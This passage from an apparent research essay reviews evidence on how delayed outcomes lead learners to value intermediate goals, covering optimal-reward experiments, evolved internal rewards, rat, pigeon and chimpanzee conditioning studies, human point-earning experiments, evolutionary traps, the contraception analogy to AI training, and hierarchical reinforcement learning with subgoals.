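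With a planning depth of zero, the bird behaved randomly whatever its reward. With a depth of eight or nine, no internal reward could do better than the reward for eating. At depths in between, the internal reward helped a great deal, in some cases at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

This is good evidence that an agent benefits from an internal reward when the outcome lies beyond its horizon, and that the benefit disappears once the horizon is long enough. The researchers varied the horizon and kept the distance to the worm fixed, but for a planner of this kind, shortening the horizon has much the same effect as moving the outcome further away.

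It is weaker evidence about intermediate goals. An agent that wants to do whatever it has not done recently isn't trying to reach any particular state on the way to the worm. The researchers chose this feature because they expected it to encourage exploration, and the search could only set its weight. If other features had been available, the search might have selected a reward for being in the right corridor.

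Another of their experiments used such a reward in a task called Acrobot, where the agent must swing the tip of a two-part arm above a line in as few steps as possible. The agent could receive a reward for the height of the tip as well as a fixed reward or penalty per step. The best reward was about −0.1 plus the height, and it beat a plain per-step penalty at all but the coarsest level of detail in the agent's value estimates. Height is a true intermediate goal here because the tip has to rise before it can cross the line.

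Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from an internal reward that differs from its designer's goal. Singh and colleagues argue similarly that an agent would need only the reward for fitness if it lived long enough in an unchanging environment and had a learning method guaranteed to find the best policy. But they did not measure how the benefit of other rewards changes as life gets longer. Fitness also counts the time an agent spends learning, so faster learning would have some benefit even for a long-lived agent.

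A planner with a limited horizon could use a value estimate instead of an internal reward. Robson compares utility to the scores that the chess program Deep Blue gave to pieces and positions because it could not search to the end of the game. Such a score estimates the chance of winning from a position, and the program applies it only where its search stops. An internal reward for taking the queen would count wherever the capture occurred in the plan. Sorg (2011) compares the two approaches in *The Optimal Reward Problem* and shows that a suitable reward function can do anything that a score at the edge of the search can do. The best rewards gave better results in several kinds of planner, including in the board game Othello. In *Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Guo, Singh and colleagues (2016) used a related method to learn reward bonuses for planners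 in Atari games, where limited depth and sparse rewards can both lead to poor play.

If these results carry over to evolution, selection on animals that plan only a little way ahead could favour making intermediate steps rewarding in themselves over having the animals learn that those steps predict later success. Rewards of this kind are also harder to unlearn than predictions.

### Internal rewards that evolve or learn from the final result

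Singh and colleagues searched their reward functions exhaustively, which is practical only for small sets. In 1991, David Ackley and Michael Littman had already let a population of agents evolve its evaluations. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) describes each of these agents as inheriting the starting weights of two neural networks. The action network selected the agent's actions, and learning changed it during the agent's life. The evaluation network rated how well things were going and guided that learning, but it stayed fixed throughout the agent's life.

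In this arrangement, selection can act on the evaluation network only through its effect on what agents learn. If agents inherit an action network that already produces good behaviour, a faulty evaluation network does little harm at first, and mutations in it can accumulate. The agents would then behave well without having good goals. The fault would show up only if they lived long enough, or met something new enough, for learning to change their inherited behaviour.

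In 2019, Jaderberg and colleagues applied the idea to a much more complex task, capture the flag, where the outcome that mattered was winning the match. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* that game points for events such as tagging an opponent carrying the flag narrowed the search for internal rewards, and that an evolutionary method optimized the value of each event. People had chosen the events, so the evolutionary process did not have to discover which intermediate steps might matter.

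Evolving rewards this way takes a lot of computation. Zheng, Oh and Singh had proposed a less computationally demanding approach in 2018, using gradients to train a neural network that computes the internal reward. Wang and colleagues combine the two ideas. Their agent learns from a weighted sum of events, and an outer process adjusts the weights. At each update, the outer process compares the direction of policy change that would raise the total internal reward with the direction that would raise the total true reward, then adjusts the weights to bring the two closer together.

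In one of their tests, an agent on a 5 × 5 grid comes across apples and poison, but the reward of 1 or −1 arrives ten steps after it reaches one of them. The internal reward can come at once, because eating an apple and eating poison are both on the list of events. In another test, the agent has to fight a monster and will win only if it has picked up a weapon, so the internal reward can be given for getting the weapon. Across five tasks, their method learned faster and performed better than the methods they compared it with.

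The outer process in these systems still faces the credit-assignment problem, because it must determine from late results which events should be rewarded. Wang and colleagues' method does this with noisy Monte Carlo returns. The advantage is that the outer process can combine evidence from many episodes, while the policy learns from quick feedback in each one. The delay was the same throughout each task, so the experiments do not show whether a longer delay would have changed which events became rewarding.

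### When the environment changes

An internal reward that a learner cannot revise could become harmful when the environment changes, as the taste for food did in the table above. Something similar happens to wild animals in evolutionary traps, where a cue that was once reliable leads to a bad choice.

Sorg and colleagues ran a small test with two environments. In the first, the middle of the map was a dark room where the agent could not tell two locations apart. In the second, if the agent tried to pass a fan, it was nearly always blown away from the worm. In both, the agent did better to take the long way round. They found the best internal reward for each environment and then tried it in the other.

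| Reward | Worms per 1,000 steps, dark room | Worms per 1,000 steps, fan |
|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 13.8 | 33.5 |
| Best for the dark room | 89.5 | 78.2 |
| Best for the fan | 89.6 | 80.6 |
| Approximately optimal agent | 90.3 | 82.6 |

Each reward worked almost as well in the environment it was not designed for. The largest component of both was a penalty for going where the agent's predictions were often wrong, which was useful in both environments. But the two environments were similar, and neither made the internal reward misleading. A harder test would have put the worms only in unpredictable parts of the corridors.

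Other evolving agents can also change the environment. Abrantes and colleagues argue that selection gradually aligns an animal's internal reward with its fitness, but that the fitness of any behaviour keeps changing as other animals evolve. There may therefore be no final reward function for evolution to settle on. Their simulation avoids this problem by giving agents a fixed reward for the survival and reproduction of the genes they carry, including copies in relatives. These agents became better at surviving and reproducing than agents produced by a leading evolutionary algorithm. A direct reward for fitness can therefore work well when something can calculate it for the learner, as the simulation did here, but animals have nothing that does this for them.

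*Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025) simulates creatures whose internal rewards change along with the environment. The creatures eat, move, trade and reproduce, and they must obtain enough energy to survive. Each inherits from its mother a set of reward weights and an expectation of how much reward each component will bring. When it becomes a parent, it passes on versions of both that it has adjusted based on its own experience. The program has no explicit fitness score, so the creatures succeed only by surviving and having offspring.

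In Bailey's study, the population gave up a behaviour that was rewarding at first but harmful in the long run, did more of a beneficial one, and responded appropriately to new objects. This shows that a harmful internal reward can disappear without outside correction. However, the creatures pass on what they have learned about their rewards, which ordinary genetic inheritance does not allow. The result may therefore be better evidence about learning across generations, as in human culture, than about how quickly natural selection would remove a harmful taste.

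None of these experiments holds an evolved internal reward fixed, breaks the link between that reward and fitness, and measures the resulting loss of fitness. The argument for expecting such failures relies on the formal models, whose assumptions directly imply them.

### From simulated lives to evolution and gradient training

The simulations show that selection for a late or distant outcome can favour learners with other goals, and that these learners can outperform ones that pursue the outcome directly. They provide less evidence about which goals real evolution would produce, because researchers chose which features could be rewarded and in most cases also defined fitness. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, fitness was the number of meals, so the results can explain why evolved learners would value opening boxes, but not why they would value food, since eating was already the outcome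 selected for.

Real evolution may also fail to find the best reward. Samuelson and Swinkels expect it to get close, because in their model each small change in taste towards the best value raises fitness. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, are more doubtful, stressing that organisms evolve to do well enough, not to maximize anything, and that chance and relaxed selection also shape them. In their view, organisms need to stay within limits, such as a safe temperature range, and no single reward that the agent adds up and maximizes can fully represent such needs.

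The analogy between evolution and training a neural network depends on where learning takes place. An animal inherits its internal reward through evolution and learns from it throughout its life. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer supplies the reward and training adjusts the policy directly, so the agent needs no internal reward. The analogy fits better when the trained network itself learns or searches for good actions while it is running, as in the systems that Hubinger and colleagues consider. Training could then correspond to evolution, and the network's own objective to the internal reward.

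Even then, gradient training might store more of the solution as fixed behaviour. In the box experiment, the positions of the boxes varied between lives, so they could not become part of the inherited reward and the agent had to learn them. The need to open boxes stayed constant, so opening them became rewarding. A network trained on a single arrangement could store the route, but a general goal such as opening boxes, and a way to work out how to achieve it, would be more useful to a network trained on many arrangements.

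The formal models also predict that intermediate goals should become less advantageous as learners improve. Samuelson and Swinkels' agent needs no taste for intermediate goals once it understands its situation, and Sorg and colleagues' planner needs no internal reward once it can look far enough ahead. Once a network is capable enough, selection would favour pursuing the rewarded outcome itself, or the reward. But a goal the network acquired earlier could survive if it didn't lower the reward, like an unnecessary backup under GRPO.

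## Evidence from animals and people

In the laboratory, an experimenter can set how many seconds pass between an animal's choice and its food, and add or remove a signal in between. Animal learning is therefore one of the few fields where researchers have varied delay while keeping the rest of the task the same.

Grice (1948), in *The Relation of Secondary Reinforcement to Delayed Reward in Visual Discrimination Learning*, trained rats to choose a white alley over a black one. A correct choice led to food after a delay of 0 to 10 seconds, which the rats spent in a grey section that looked the same after either choice. Longer delays slowed learning sharply. Rats with a five-second delay needed hundreds of trials, and most of those with a ten-second delay had not learned after more than a thousand.

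Grice then kept the delay at five seconds but fed some rats in a box of the same colour as the correct alley, which was white. These rats learned much faster. They associated white with eating, so entering the white alley rewarded them immediately. Psychologists call such a signal a conditioned or secondary reinforcer. It works like the high value estimates that temporal-difference learning gives to the states before a reward.

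The delay made the signal more useful for learning, but the experiment does not show that the delay made the signal more attractive. A white box would come to predict food even if the food arrived immediately.

In *Hippocampal lesions facilitate instrumental learning with delayed reinforcement but induce impulsive choice*, rats learned to press a lever for food that came immediately, after 10 seconds or after 20 seconds. By the sixth session, rats with longer delays pressed less. Damage to the hippocampus, a brain area involved in memory, reduced this effect. Rats with the damage pressed less than intact rats when there was no delay, but more when the delay was 20 seconds. The same kind of damage also made rats choose more impulsively, so an animal can learn better across a delay and still be less willing to wait.

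Rats can learn some things over much longer delays, even with no signal during the delay. Garcia, Ervin and Koelling (1966), in *Learning with Prolonged Delay of Reinforcement*, found that rats learned to avoid a sweet drink even when the injection that made them ill came more than an hour later. Ten seconds is therefore not a general limit on the delay over which rats can learn. Rats seem to have evolved to connect a taste with later illness, but not a white alley with later food.

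### Signals that help without becoming valuable

The effect of a delay also depends on where the animal waits. Perin (1943), in *A Quantitative Investigation of the Delay-of-Reinforcement Gradient*, compared earlier experiments and noted that delay did not impair learning when rats waited in the feeding compartment, but a one-minute wait outside it did. Perin attributed this to secondary reinforcement. The compartment was associated with food, so reaching it was rewarding even before the food came.

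Another explanation is that a signal helps the animal remember what it did. *Marking in a Visual Operant Discrimination in Pigeons* (Edgar, 1984) reviews experiments in which David Lieberman and colleagues picked rats up just after they had chosen an arm of a maze, whether the choice was right or wrong. The rats then waited 60 seconds in a box or in their home cage before returning to the start, where they got food if they had chosen correctly. They learned well. Because handling followed both choices, any value it gained as a conditioned reinforcer could not have strengthened the right choice more than the wrong one.

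Lieberman and colleagues proposed that a surprising event makes the animal search its memory for a cause, which marks the latest choice as important. The animal is then more likely to recall that choice when food arrives. In one of their experiments with a two-minute delay, a brief light or burst of noise worked even better than handling, while rats without any marker failed to learn. In other experiments, rats learned more slowly if the marker came 30 seconds after the choice, which suggests that the marker did more than make them alert.

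Edgar tried to produce the same effect in pigeons. Markers gave no benefit in eight experiments with separate trials, but they gave a clear benefit in three experiments where the pigeons could peck continuously. The effect of marking therefore depends on the procedure. In reinforcement-learning terms, marking is more like identifying the responsible action in hindsight than assigning value to intermediate states.

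Rats can sometimes learn from a delayed outcome without a marker or a valued signal. In a 1978 thesis, Barnes found that rats could learn over a one-minute delay if they spent it in their home cage, but not if they spent it in the start box. According to Barnes, the older view, held by Grice and others, was that learning over a delay always depends on a chain of events linking the action to the outcome.

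Grindle (2005), in *Human Learning When Reinforcement Is Delayed*, compared the two kinds of signal in children with autism who were learning to match items, with each reward delayed by five seconds. In one condition, a signal with learned value followed only correct answers, while in another, a neutral marker followed every answer. The valued signal seemed more efficient at first, but with better teaching methods the two worked equally well, and both worked better than a delay with no signal. In four laboratory experiments with adults, Grindle found a marking effect only in the one that adequately controlled for people's use of words to help themselves.

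These results mean that a signal's helpfulness is weaker evidence that it has become a learned goal. To show that an animal values a signal, an experimenter has to test whether the animal will work to get it.

### Working for tokens

In a study published in 1936, the Yale psychologist John Wolfe taught six chimpanzees to buy grapes by putting poker chips into a vending machine. They could earn the chips by lifting a weighted handle on another machine. According to *Payday for Primates* (1947), a popular account of the study in Natural History, the chimpanzees worked as readily for chips as for grapes, but would not work for brass slugs that fitted the slot but bought nothing.

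In one ten-minute session, a chimpanzee called Moos lifted an 18-pound handle until he had 185 chips. When Wolfe gave him 30 chips before he started, he lifted it 13 times. Without free chips, he nearly always managed at least 100. This suggests that Moos wanted chips for what they would buy, since he worked less when he already had enough to exchange for plenty of grapes. But he could also have wanted chips for their own sake and worked less because he had enough of them.

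Delay affected the chimpanzees differently. One, Velt, worked hard when he could spend each chip at once, but stopped when he had to wait an hour. Moos and another chimpanzee, Bimba, kept working for chips they could not spend until the next day. Yet when Moos had to wait several minutes for a grape after inserting a chip, he shook the machine. Holding a token apparently made waiting easier, at least for some animals, but three chimpanzees are too few to support a general claim.

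*Payday for Primates* also describes a capuchin monkey named Trader who exchanged coloured chips for food. He sometimes handed over green chips, which bought bread he would not eat, and yellow ones, which bought nothing. He usually did this after eating a lot of his favourite food. Perhaps he had come to enjoy trading, or was acting out of habit.

Later studies extended the method to other species. Allen and Kupfer (2023), in *Token Reinforcement*, describe rats that pressed levers for marbles and pigeons that pecked to turn on lamps, which they could later exchange for food. In the 1960s, Teodoro Ayllon and Nathan Azrin introduced tokens for patients in a psychiatric hospital, who earned them for activities such as self-care and jobs. To check that the tokens caused the improvement, Ayllon and Azrin withdrew them or gave them out regardless of what patients did. The effect depended on patients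 having to earn the tokens. Brosnan and de Waal (2005) summarise earlier work as showing that chimpanzees respond similarly to a token and to the food it represents.

How much a signal is worth depends on which part of the wait it shortens. Fantino (1969), in *Choice and Rate of Reinforcement*, studied pigeons that could peck either of two keys. After a while, pecking produced the signal belonging to that key, and food followed after a further delay. Fantino proposed that the share of pecks on key A would be

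(T − t_A) / [(T − t_A) + (T − t_B)]

where T is the average time to food from the start of a trial, and t_A and t_B are the times to food once signal A or signal B has appeared. Suppose food takes 60 seconds on average, but comes 10 seconds after signal A and 40 seconds after signal B. Signal A then saves 50 seconds and signal B saves 20, so the pigeon should make about 71% of its pecks on key A.

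On this account, a signal becomes more valuable with a longer wait before it and less valuable with a longer wait after it. The claim that delayed outcomes produce valued intermediate events is therefore too vague. If delay makes an intermediate event more attractive, the effect should be strongest when the event is hard to reach and the outcome follows soon afterwards.

### Dopamine responses to cues

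The brain seems to compute something like the error that temporal-difference learning uses to carry value back from a reward. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) examined recordings from dopamine neurons in monkeys that received drops of juice. At first, the neurons fired when unexpected juice arrived. After a light or sound had regularly come before the juice, they fired at the cue instead of at the juice. If the juice then failed to appear, their firing fell below its usual rate at the time the juice was due.

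The TD error in the ten-state row shifts in the same way, from the final reward to the entrance. Amo, Matias and colleagues found that the dopamine response in mice moved gradually from the reward back towards the cue, much as value moves back one state at a time (*A Gradual Temporal Shift of Dopamine Responses Mirrors the Progression of Temporal Difference Error in Machine Learning*, 2022).

Kobayashi and Schultz (2008), in *Influence of Reward Delays on Responses of Dopamine Neurons*, varied the time between cue and juice. Cues that predicted a longer wait produced weaker dopamine responses, and the juice itself produced a stronger response when it came later. These results are consistent with Fantino's rule that a wait after a signal lowers the signal's value. They are evidence against the idea that a longer delay between a cue and its reward will by itself make the cue more rewarding.

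A dopamine response to a cue could also occur if the animal treats the cue only as a prediction of juice. The drop in firing when the juice doesn't come could even help the animal unlearn a cue that no longer predicts it. Experimenters need something like a devaluation test to find out whether the cue has become a goal.

### What happens when the food loses its value

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation*, let rats earn one kind of food by pressing a lever and gave them another kind free. They then paired the earned food with illness for some rats and the free food with illness for others, so that each group became averse to one food. Rats averse to the earned food later pressed less than the others, so they had evidently been pressing to get that particular food.

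More practice can remove this flexibility. Adams (1982), in *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation*, found that devaluation reduced pressing after 100 rewarded presses but not after 500. Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams (1983) found that the training schedule mattered too. Rats kept pressing for devalued food if it had been available only at certain times during training, so that pressing faster earned little extra, but not if every press had counted towards the next pellet.

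Habits have been harder to produce in people than in animals. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five experiments, none of which showed that longer training made people less sensitive to devaluation. Either the training was too short, or people can easily override a habit when they know an experimenter has changed what an outcome is worth.

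None of those studies varied delay, but Urcelay and Jonkman (2019) did in *Delayed Rewards Facilitate Habit Formation*. They trained rats to press a lever for food that came either immediately or after a delay. Devaluing the food reduced pressing in the rats that had received it immediately, but not in those that had received it late. This result supports the rival account that training produces habits, since nothing in it suggests that the rats with delayed food had acquired a new goal in place of the food.

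Sequences of actions are more informative about intermediate goals than a single lever press, which offers little opportunity for one to form. Balleine, Garner and colleagues (1995), in *Motivational Control of Heterogeneous Instrumental Chains*, trained hungry rats to perform one action and then another to get food. When the rats were less hungry, they immediately did less of the second action. They did less of the first only if they had already eaten the food while not hungry and so learned that it was worth less to them in that state. The first action thus depended on a learned value that could be out of date, like the estimates of a TD learner whose reward has disappeared.

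### Pursuing the cue at the expense of the food

In some experiments, animals pursue the signal itself. Flagel, Clark and colleagues (2011), in *A Selective Role for Dopamine in Stimulus–Reward Learning*, put rats in a cage where a lever appeared for eight seconds and withdrew, and then a pellet dropped into a cup. The rats got the pellet whatever they did. When the lever appeared, some rats, called goal-trackers, went to the cup, while others, called sign-trackers, went to the lever and often sniffed and bit it.

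Both kinds of rat had learned that the lever predicted food. In sign-trackers, the dopamine response moved from the food to the lever, as in the monkeys, but in goal-trackers it did not. A drug that blocks dopamine prevented rats from learning to approach the lever but not from learning to approach the cup. Predicting food was therefore not enough to make the lever attractive. Delay could not explain the difference between the rats, since every rat waited eight seconds.

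Sign-trackers will also learn a new action to make the lever appear. Robinson and Flagel (2009) let rats poke their noses into a hole to bring out the lever briefly, without food. Sign-trackers poked more than goal-trackers. A habit of approaching the lever would not explain this, because the rats had never poked their noses into the hole for food.

It is less clear whether the rats wanted the lever for its own sake. Morrison, Bamkole and Nicola (2015) reported that sign-tracking continued after the food had lost its value, while goal-tracking declined. But Derman, Schneider and colleagues (2018) found that devaluing the food reduced sign-tracking. How much the rats' interest in the lever depends on expecting food may vary with the procedure.

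Pigeons will peck at a signal for food even when pecking makes them lose the food. Williams and Williams (1969), in *Auto-Maintenance in the Pigeon*, lit a key shortly before food arrived, but cancelled the food whenever the pigeon pecked the key. The pigeons kept pecking and lost much of the food they could have had by not pecking. An ordinary reinforcement learner should eventually stop, because pecking lowers its reward. Shan, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation*, note that standard actor–critic models have difficulty explaining responses of this kind, which a cue triggers regardless of what the action achieves.

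In *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961), Keller and Marian Breland, who trained animals for shows and advertisements, describe a raccoon that learned to pick up a coin and drop it into a box for food. When given two coins, the raccoon would not let go of them. It rubbed them together, dipped them into the box and pulled them out again, even though this kept it from eating. Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins to a bank, but after some weeks they began to drop the coins and root at them along the way, until they were no longer earning enough food.

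The Brelands thought the animals were slipping back into instinctive ways of handling food. Raccoons rub and wash their food, and pigs root for theirs. Greater hunger made the behaviour worse, which would be strange if the coin were only a means to eating. Coins have no natural connection with raccoons' fitness, so learning must also have contributed. The coin could have become a target for these instincts because it regularly came before food. The animals resemble the agent in the three-state example that stays at the means. However, the food did not come especially late, and the animals themselves created most of the delay.

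Delay has a clearer role in a different choice experiment. In *Suboptimal Choice Behavior by Pigeons*, Stagner and Zentall (2010) offered pigeons two options. The first led to food 20% of the time, and a colour immediately showed whether food was coming. The second led to food 50% of the time, but its colours did not show whether food was coming. The pigeons strongly preferred the first option, although it gave them less than half as much food.

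Rats had seemed more sensible because they usually took the option with more food. In *Rats Engage in Suboptimal Choice When the Delay to Food Is Sufficiently Long*, Cunningham and Shahan (2019) lengthened the wait between the signal and the food, and the rats began to give up food for the signal. The rats could not use the signal for anything, so it was not a step towards the food, but it still fits the broad definition of an intermediate goal.

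This seems to conflict with Kobayashi and Schultz's finding that longer waits weaken the response to a cue. The two can be reconciled if a long wait, which lowers the value of every signal, lowers the value of uncertain signals more. A sure sign of food would then become relatively more attractive.

### Points and pictures as goals

People also work for things they can use only by exchanging them for something else. In *Medium Maximization*, Hsee, Yu and colleagues (2003) offered students a six-minute task that earned vanilla ice cream or a seven-minute task that earned pistachio. Some students instead earned 60 points for the short task or 100 for the long one, and could exchange 60 points for vanilla or 100 for pistachio. The points had no other use and didn't change the work or the ice cream, but they made many more students choose the longer task.

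In *Overearning* (2013), Hsee, Zhang and colleagues let people listen to pleasant music or interrupt it with an unpleasant noise to earn chocolates. Afterwards they could eat the chocolates but not take any home. People who earned at a high rate collected about eleven on average and ate about four. They behaved much like the agent that collected surplus keys, except that they knew the rules and could have worked out when to stop.

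Neither result depended on a long delay, since people could spend their points or eat their chocolates within minutes. Hsee and colleagues attribute the first result to people's focus on the immediate payoff of their effort, but they did not compare points that buy something now with points that buy it next month. That comparison would show whether delay makes points more attractive or only makes people forget what the points were for.

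People can also adopt a goal that has no history of reward. In *Reward Function Compression Facilitates Goal-Dependent Reinforcement Learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2025), participants had to learn by trial and error which of three keys went with each of six pictures. In some blocks, a correct answer earned "+1". In others, each trial began with two abstract images, one labelled "Goal" and the other "Nongoal". A correct answer then produced the goal image, and a wrong answer produced the nongoal image. People could still learn from these images, even though the images had never been paired with food, money or points.

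People learned less well from goal images than from points, even when the same image was the goal throughout a block. Among the 54 people in the first experiment, performance fell further as the number of different goal images rose from one to four. They could still recognise the right image when it appeared, so forgetting the goal does not explain the problem. Molinaro and Collins suggest that people at first hold the goal in working memory, which leaves less capacity for learning what to do.

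A second experiment with 51 people tested whether a simple rule would help. All blocks used the same number of figures, which varied in shape, colour and fill. In some blocks, a single feature identified the goals. For example, every goal was a filled figure. In other blocks, people had to consider all three features together. They learned better with the simple rule. They also recognised goals faster over time, especially with the simple rule. Molinaro and Collins infer that people compress a goal into a short rule and move it into long-term memory, where they can apply it with little effort.

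Someone who keeps judging success by the rule "collect points" may eventually apply it without thinking of what the points are for, which might help explain how a means turns into an end. The experiments did not test this, though. Instructions made the images into goals, feedback was immediate, and nobody checked whether people still cared about the images after the task ended.

### When evolved preferences misfire

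The internal rewards that evolution has given animals can also occur without the outcomes they once led to. Sheffield and Roby (1950) found in *Reward Value of a Non-Nutritive Sweet Taste* that hungry rats would learn and keep performing a response for saccharin, which is sweet but has no food value. A rat tastes sweetness within a second, while the benefit of a meal takes much longer to appear.

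In *Food Reward in the Absence of Taste Receptor Signaling*, de Araujo, Oliveira-Maia and colleagues (2008) showed that mice unable to taste sweetness still came to prefer sugar water, apparently because they could detect its calories after drinking it. An evolved proxy such as taste, which gives fast feedback, can therefore work alongside a slower signal that is closer to what the body needs.

In the wild, misfires can do much more harm. *Beetles on the Bottle* (Gwynne and Rentz, 1983) describes male jewel beetles in Western Australia that tried to mate with discarded beer bottles. The bottles were brown and shiny, with small bumps near the base that reflected light much as a female's wing covers do. The males were persistent, and ants attacked and killed one that stayed on a bottle.

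Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998), in *Why Do Mayflies Lay Their Eggs en Masse on Dry Asphalt Roads?*, found that mayflies similarly mistake asphalt for water because they recognise water by the way its surface polarises reflected light. Dark, smooth asphalt polarises light in the same way, sometimes more strongly than a stream does. Eggs laid on the road dry out and die.

The mayfly is an extreme case of delayed feedback. An adult lives for a few hours or days and usually dies before its eggs hatch, so it can't learn where to lay them from the result. Any guidance has to come from an inherited response to a cue, which need not involve a goal. A mayfly might be trying to reach polarised light, or it might release its eggs whenever it detects some. The observations don't include a test like the nose-poke experiment, which would distinguish a goal from a reflex.

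Both cases are evolutionary traps, which Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002), in *Ecological and Evolutionary Traps*, trace to sudden changes in the environment. It is hard to say how common such traps are. Robertson and Hutto (2006) reviewed several dozen papers on ecological traps, in which animals settle in poor habitat while better habitat is available, and judged that only a handful had enough evidence. A convincing study must show that animals do not avoid the poor habitat and that they survive or reproduce less well there, but many of the studies had measured only one of these.

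Published cases are also a biased sample, because researchers notice animals that behave strangely and seldom write about cues that still work. Traps also don't require a late outcome. Northern quolls, small Australian predators, die soon after eating poisonous cane toads, which people introduced in 1935, so a quoll has no chance to learn from the mistake. In all these traps, the animal cannot correct its mistake in time, and a long delay is only one possible reason.

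### The dispute over human evolution

People who use evolution to predict what AI training will produce often cite contraception. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies, yet most people do not try to maximize copies of their genes, and many use contraceptives to have sex without having children. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that human behaviour diverged from what selection favoured some time after farming began, when people developed technology such as contraception much faster than selection acts.

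Contraception resembles a devaluation test in one respect. Couples who use it have sex knowing that it is unlikely to lead to a child, so they cannot be pursuing sex only as a means to offspring. They may have other aims, such as pleasure or closeness, but pursuing those also used to lead to reproduction. It is harder to say that human goals have failed by evolution's standard.

One reply is that selection never targeted fitness. Selection favours particular traits, and the favoured traits change with the environment. Dark moths, for example, did better in sooty English cities, and pale ones did better once the air was clean. Fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait at a given time. On this view, the criteria for selection kept changing, so we should not expect it to have produced minds devoted to a single abstract quantity. An AI developer, however, can keep rewarding the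 same thing throughout training.

The same reply holds that human motives have been more stable than the example of contraception suggests. Sex alone was never enough to leave descendants, because children also had to survive. People therefore evolved several separate desires, including the desire to have children and the desire to care for them. They also limited the size of their families long before modern contraceptives, sometimes through infanticide or neglect. Foragers, for whom children are more of a burden, have tended to have smaller families than farmers, for whom children are useful workers. Small modern families could then result from old motives operating in new conditions.

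This is a reasonable objection to treating contraception as a sudden change of goals. But it still assumes that people pursue sex, children and their children's welfare for their own sake, and these are all intermediate goals relative to the spread of genes. The disagreement is about how poorly these goals promote that spread, and whether AI training would be similar enough to evolution for the answer to matter.

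Others point out that the human population has grown from perhaps a few million before farming to more than eight billion now, so whatever people evolved to want has coincided with enormous reproductive success. A motive can be very different from an outcome and still produce a lot of it.

Population size is an imperfect measure, since selection depends on which genes spread relative to others, not on how well a species does. Critics of the optimistic view add that people pass up easy opportunities to spread their genes. If men cared above all about doing so, they would compete to donate sperm. Fertility is also falling. According to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*, women in more than half of all countries and areas now average fewer than 2.1 births, roughly the number that keeps a population stable without migration.

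Low fertility may not last, because selection continues. Collins and Page (2019), in *The Heritability of Fertility Makes World Population Stabilization Unlikely in the Foreseeable Future*, argue that differences in how many children people have are partly heritable, so descendants of those who have more will make up a growing share of the population. If so, evolution would correct the motives that now reduce reproduction, but this would take generations, and a proxy can cause large losses in the meantime.

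The human case provides little evidence about delay specifically. A child is born nine months after conception and may take two decades to have children of its own, but the small number of offspring and our ancestors' poor understanding of reproduction also matter, as they do in the formal models of evolved preferences. For those reasons, a strong desire for sex would have been useful even if birth had followed conception within a day. People now understand well how sex leads to children, and the desire has remained.

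## Experiments with agents that divide tasks into subgoals

Some researchers give artificial agents intermediate goals on purpose, partly to cope with late rewards. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, an upper level of the agent sets a subgoal, such as a position to reach, every k steps, and a lower level chooses the individual actions. The upper level learns from the task's reward, while the lower level receives an internal reward for reaching the subgoal, whether or not this helps with the task.

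Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps and its only reward comes at the end. With k = 25, the upper level makes 40 decisions, and the lower level receives its own reward within 25 steps. The table applies the calculation from the 1,000-state row to each level, with γ = 0.99 per decision and a learning rate of 1.

| Learner | Decisions up to its reward | Attempts until a one-step update reaches the first decision | Weight of the reward at the first decision |
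|---|---|---|---|
| Single level | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.004% |
| Upper level | 40 | 40 | 68% |
| Lower level | 25 | 25 | 79% |

The lower level also gets 40 attempts in every run. Part of the upper level's advantage comes from discounting rewards once per decision. If it discounted them at every step instead, the final reward would still count for only about 0.004% of its full value at the start of a run, but information about it would reach the start after 40 runs instead of 1,000.

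A hierarchy can also make the first success easier to find. In the ten-state row where a wrong move ends the run, an agent that chooses at random finishes about once in 1,024 runs. If a trained lower level could cross five states at a time, and the upper level only had to make two correct choices, each between two subgoals, an upper level that chose at random would succeed about once in four runs.

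Subgoals are one way to define a longer course of action. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, use the more general idea of an option, which has three parts:

- a start condition, which determines where the agent may begin the option
- a policy, which chooses actions while the option is running
- a stopping rule, which gives the probability of ending the option in each state

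In Keys and Chests, an option for fetching a key might be available whenever a key is left, move the agent toward the nearest one, and stop when the agent picks it up. An upper-level policy would choose between this option and others, such as one for opening a chest. An option doesn't need a goal, though. Moving left for about ten steps would also fit the definition.

### Where the subgoals came from

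Early methods looked for bottlenecks, which are small sets of states that an agent must pass through to reach a larger region. Klissarov and colleagues give the examples of a doorway between two rooms and a key that unlocks the later levels of a video game. In 2001, Amy McGovern and Andrew Barto searched for states that appeared in successful runs but not in failed ones. The starting state scores poorly because every failed run includes it. A key scores well if the agent picks it up in every successful run but in few failed ones. A similar comparison determines which traits spread under GRPO.

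A later version looked for states that an agent visits repeatedly while solving many different tasks. Another method, Q-Cut, needed no record of success. It treated the possible moves between states as a network of pipes and looked for the narrowest place to cut it. Once a program had found a bottleneck, it trained an option with a reward for reaching it.

Skill chaining works backwards from the outcome. The agent first learns an option that reaches the final goal, along with the region from which this option usually succeeds. Reaching that region becomes the subgoal of a second option, and so on until the chain extends back to the start. TD learning carries value back in a similar way, but skill chaining also gives each subgoal its own reward. The agent needs demonstrations or some other way of reaching the outcome before it can learn the first option.

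In feudal reinforcement learning, which Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 1993, "managers" set subgoals for "workers" and reward them for success. FeUdal Networks, a 2017 version with deep neural networks, rewarded the worker for moving in the direction that the manager chose. HIRO, from 2018, made each subgoal a desired change of state g and gave the worker the reward

r = −‖s + g − s′‖

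where s is the state before the step and s′ the state after it. The reward is zero if the worker produces exactly the change requested and more negative the further it misses. The worker therefore gets feedback at every step, even if the task's own reward is a long way off.

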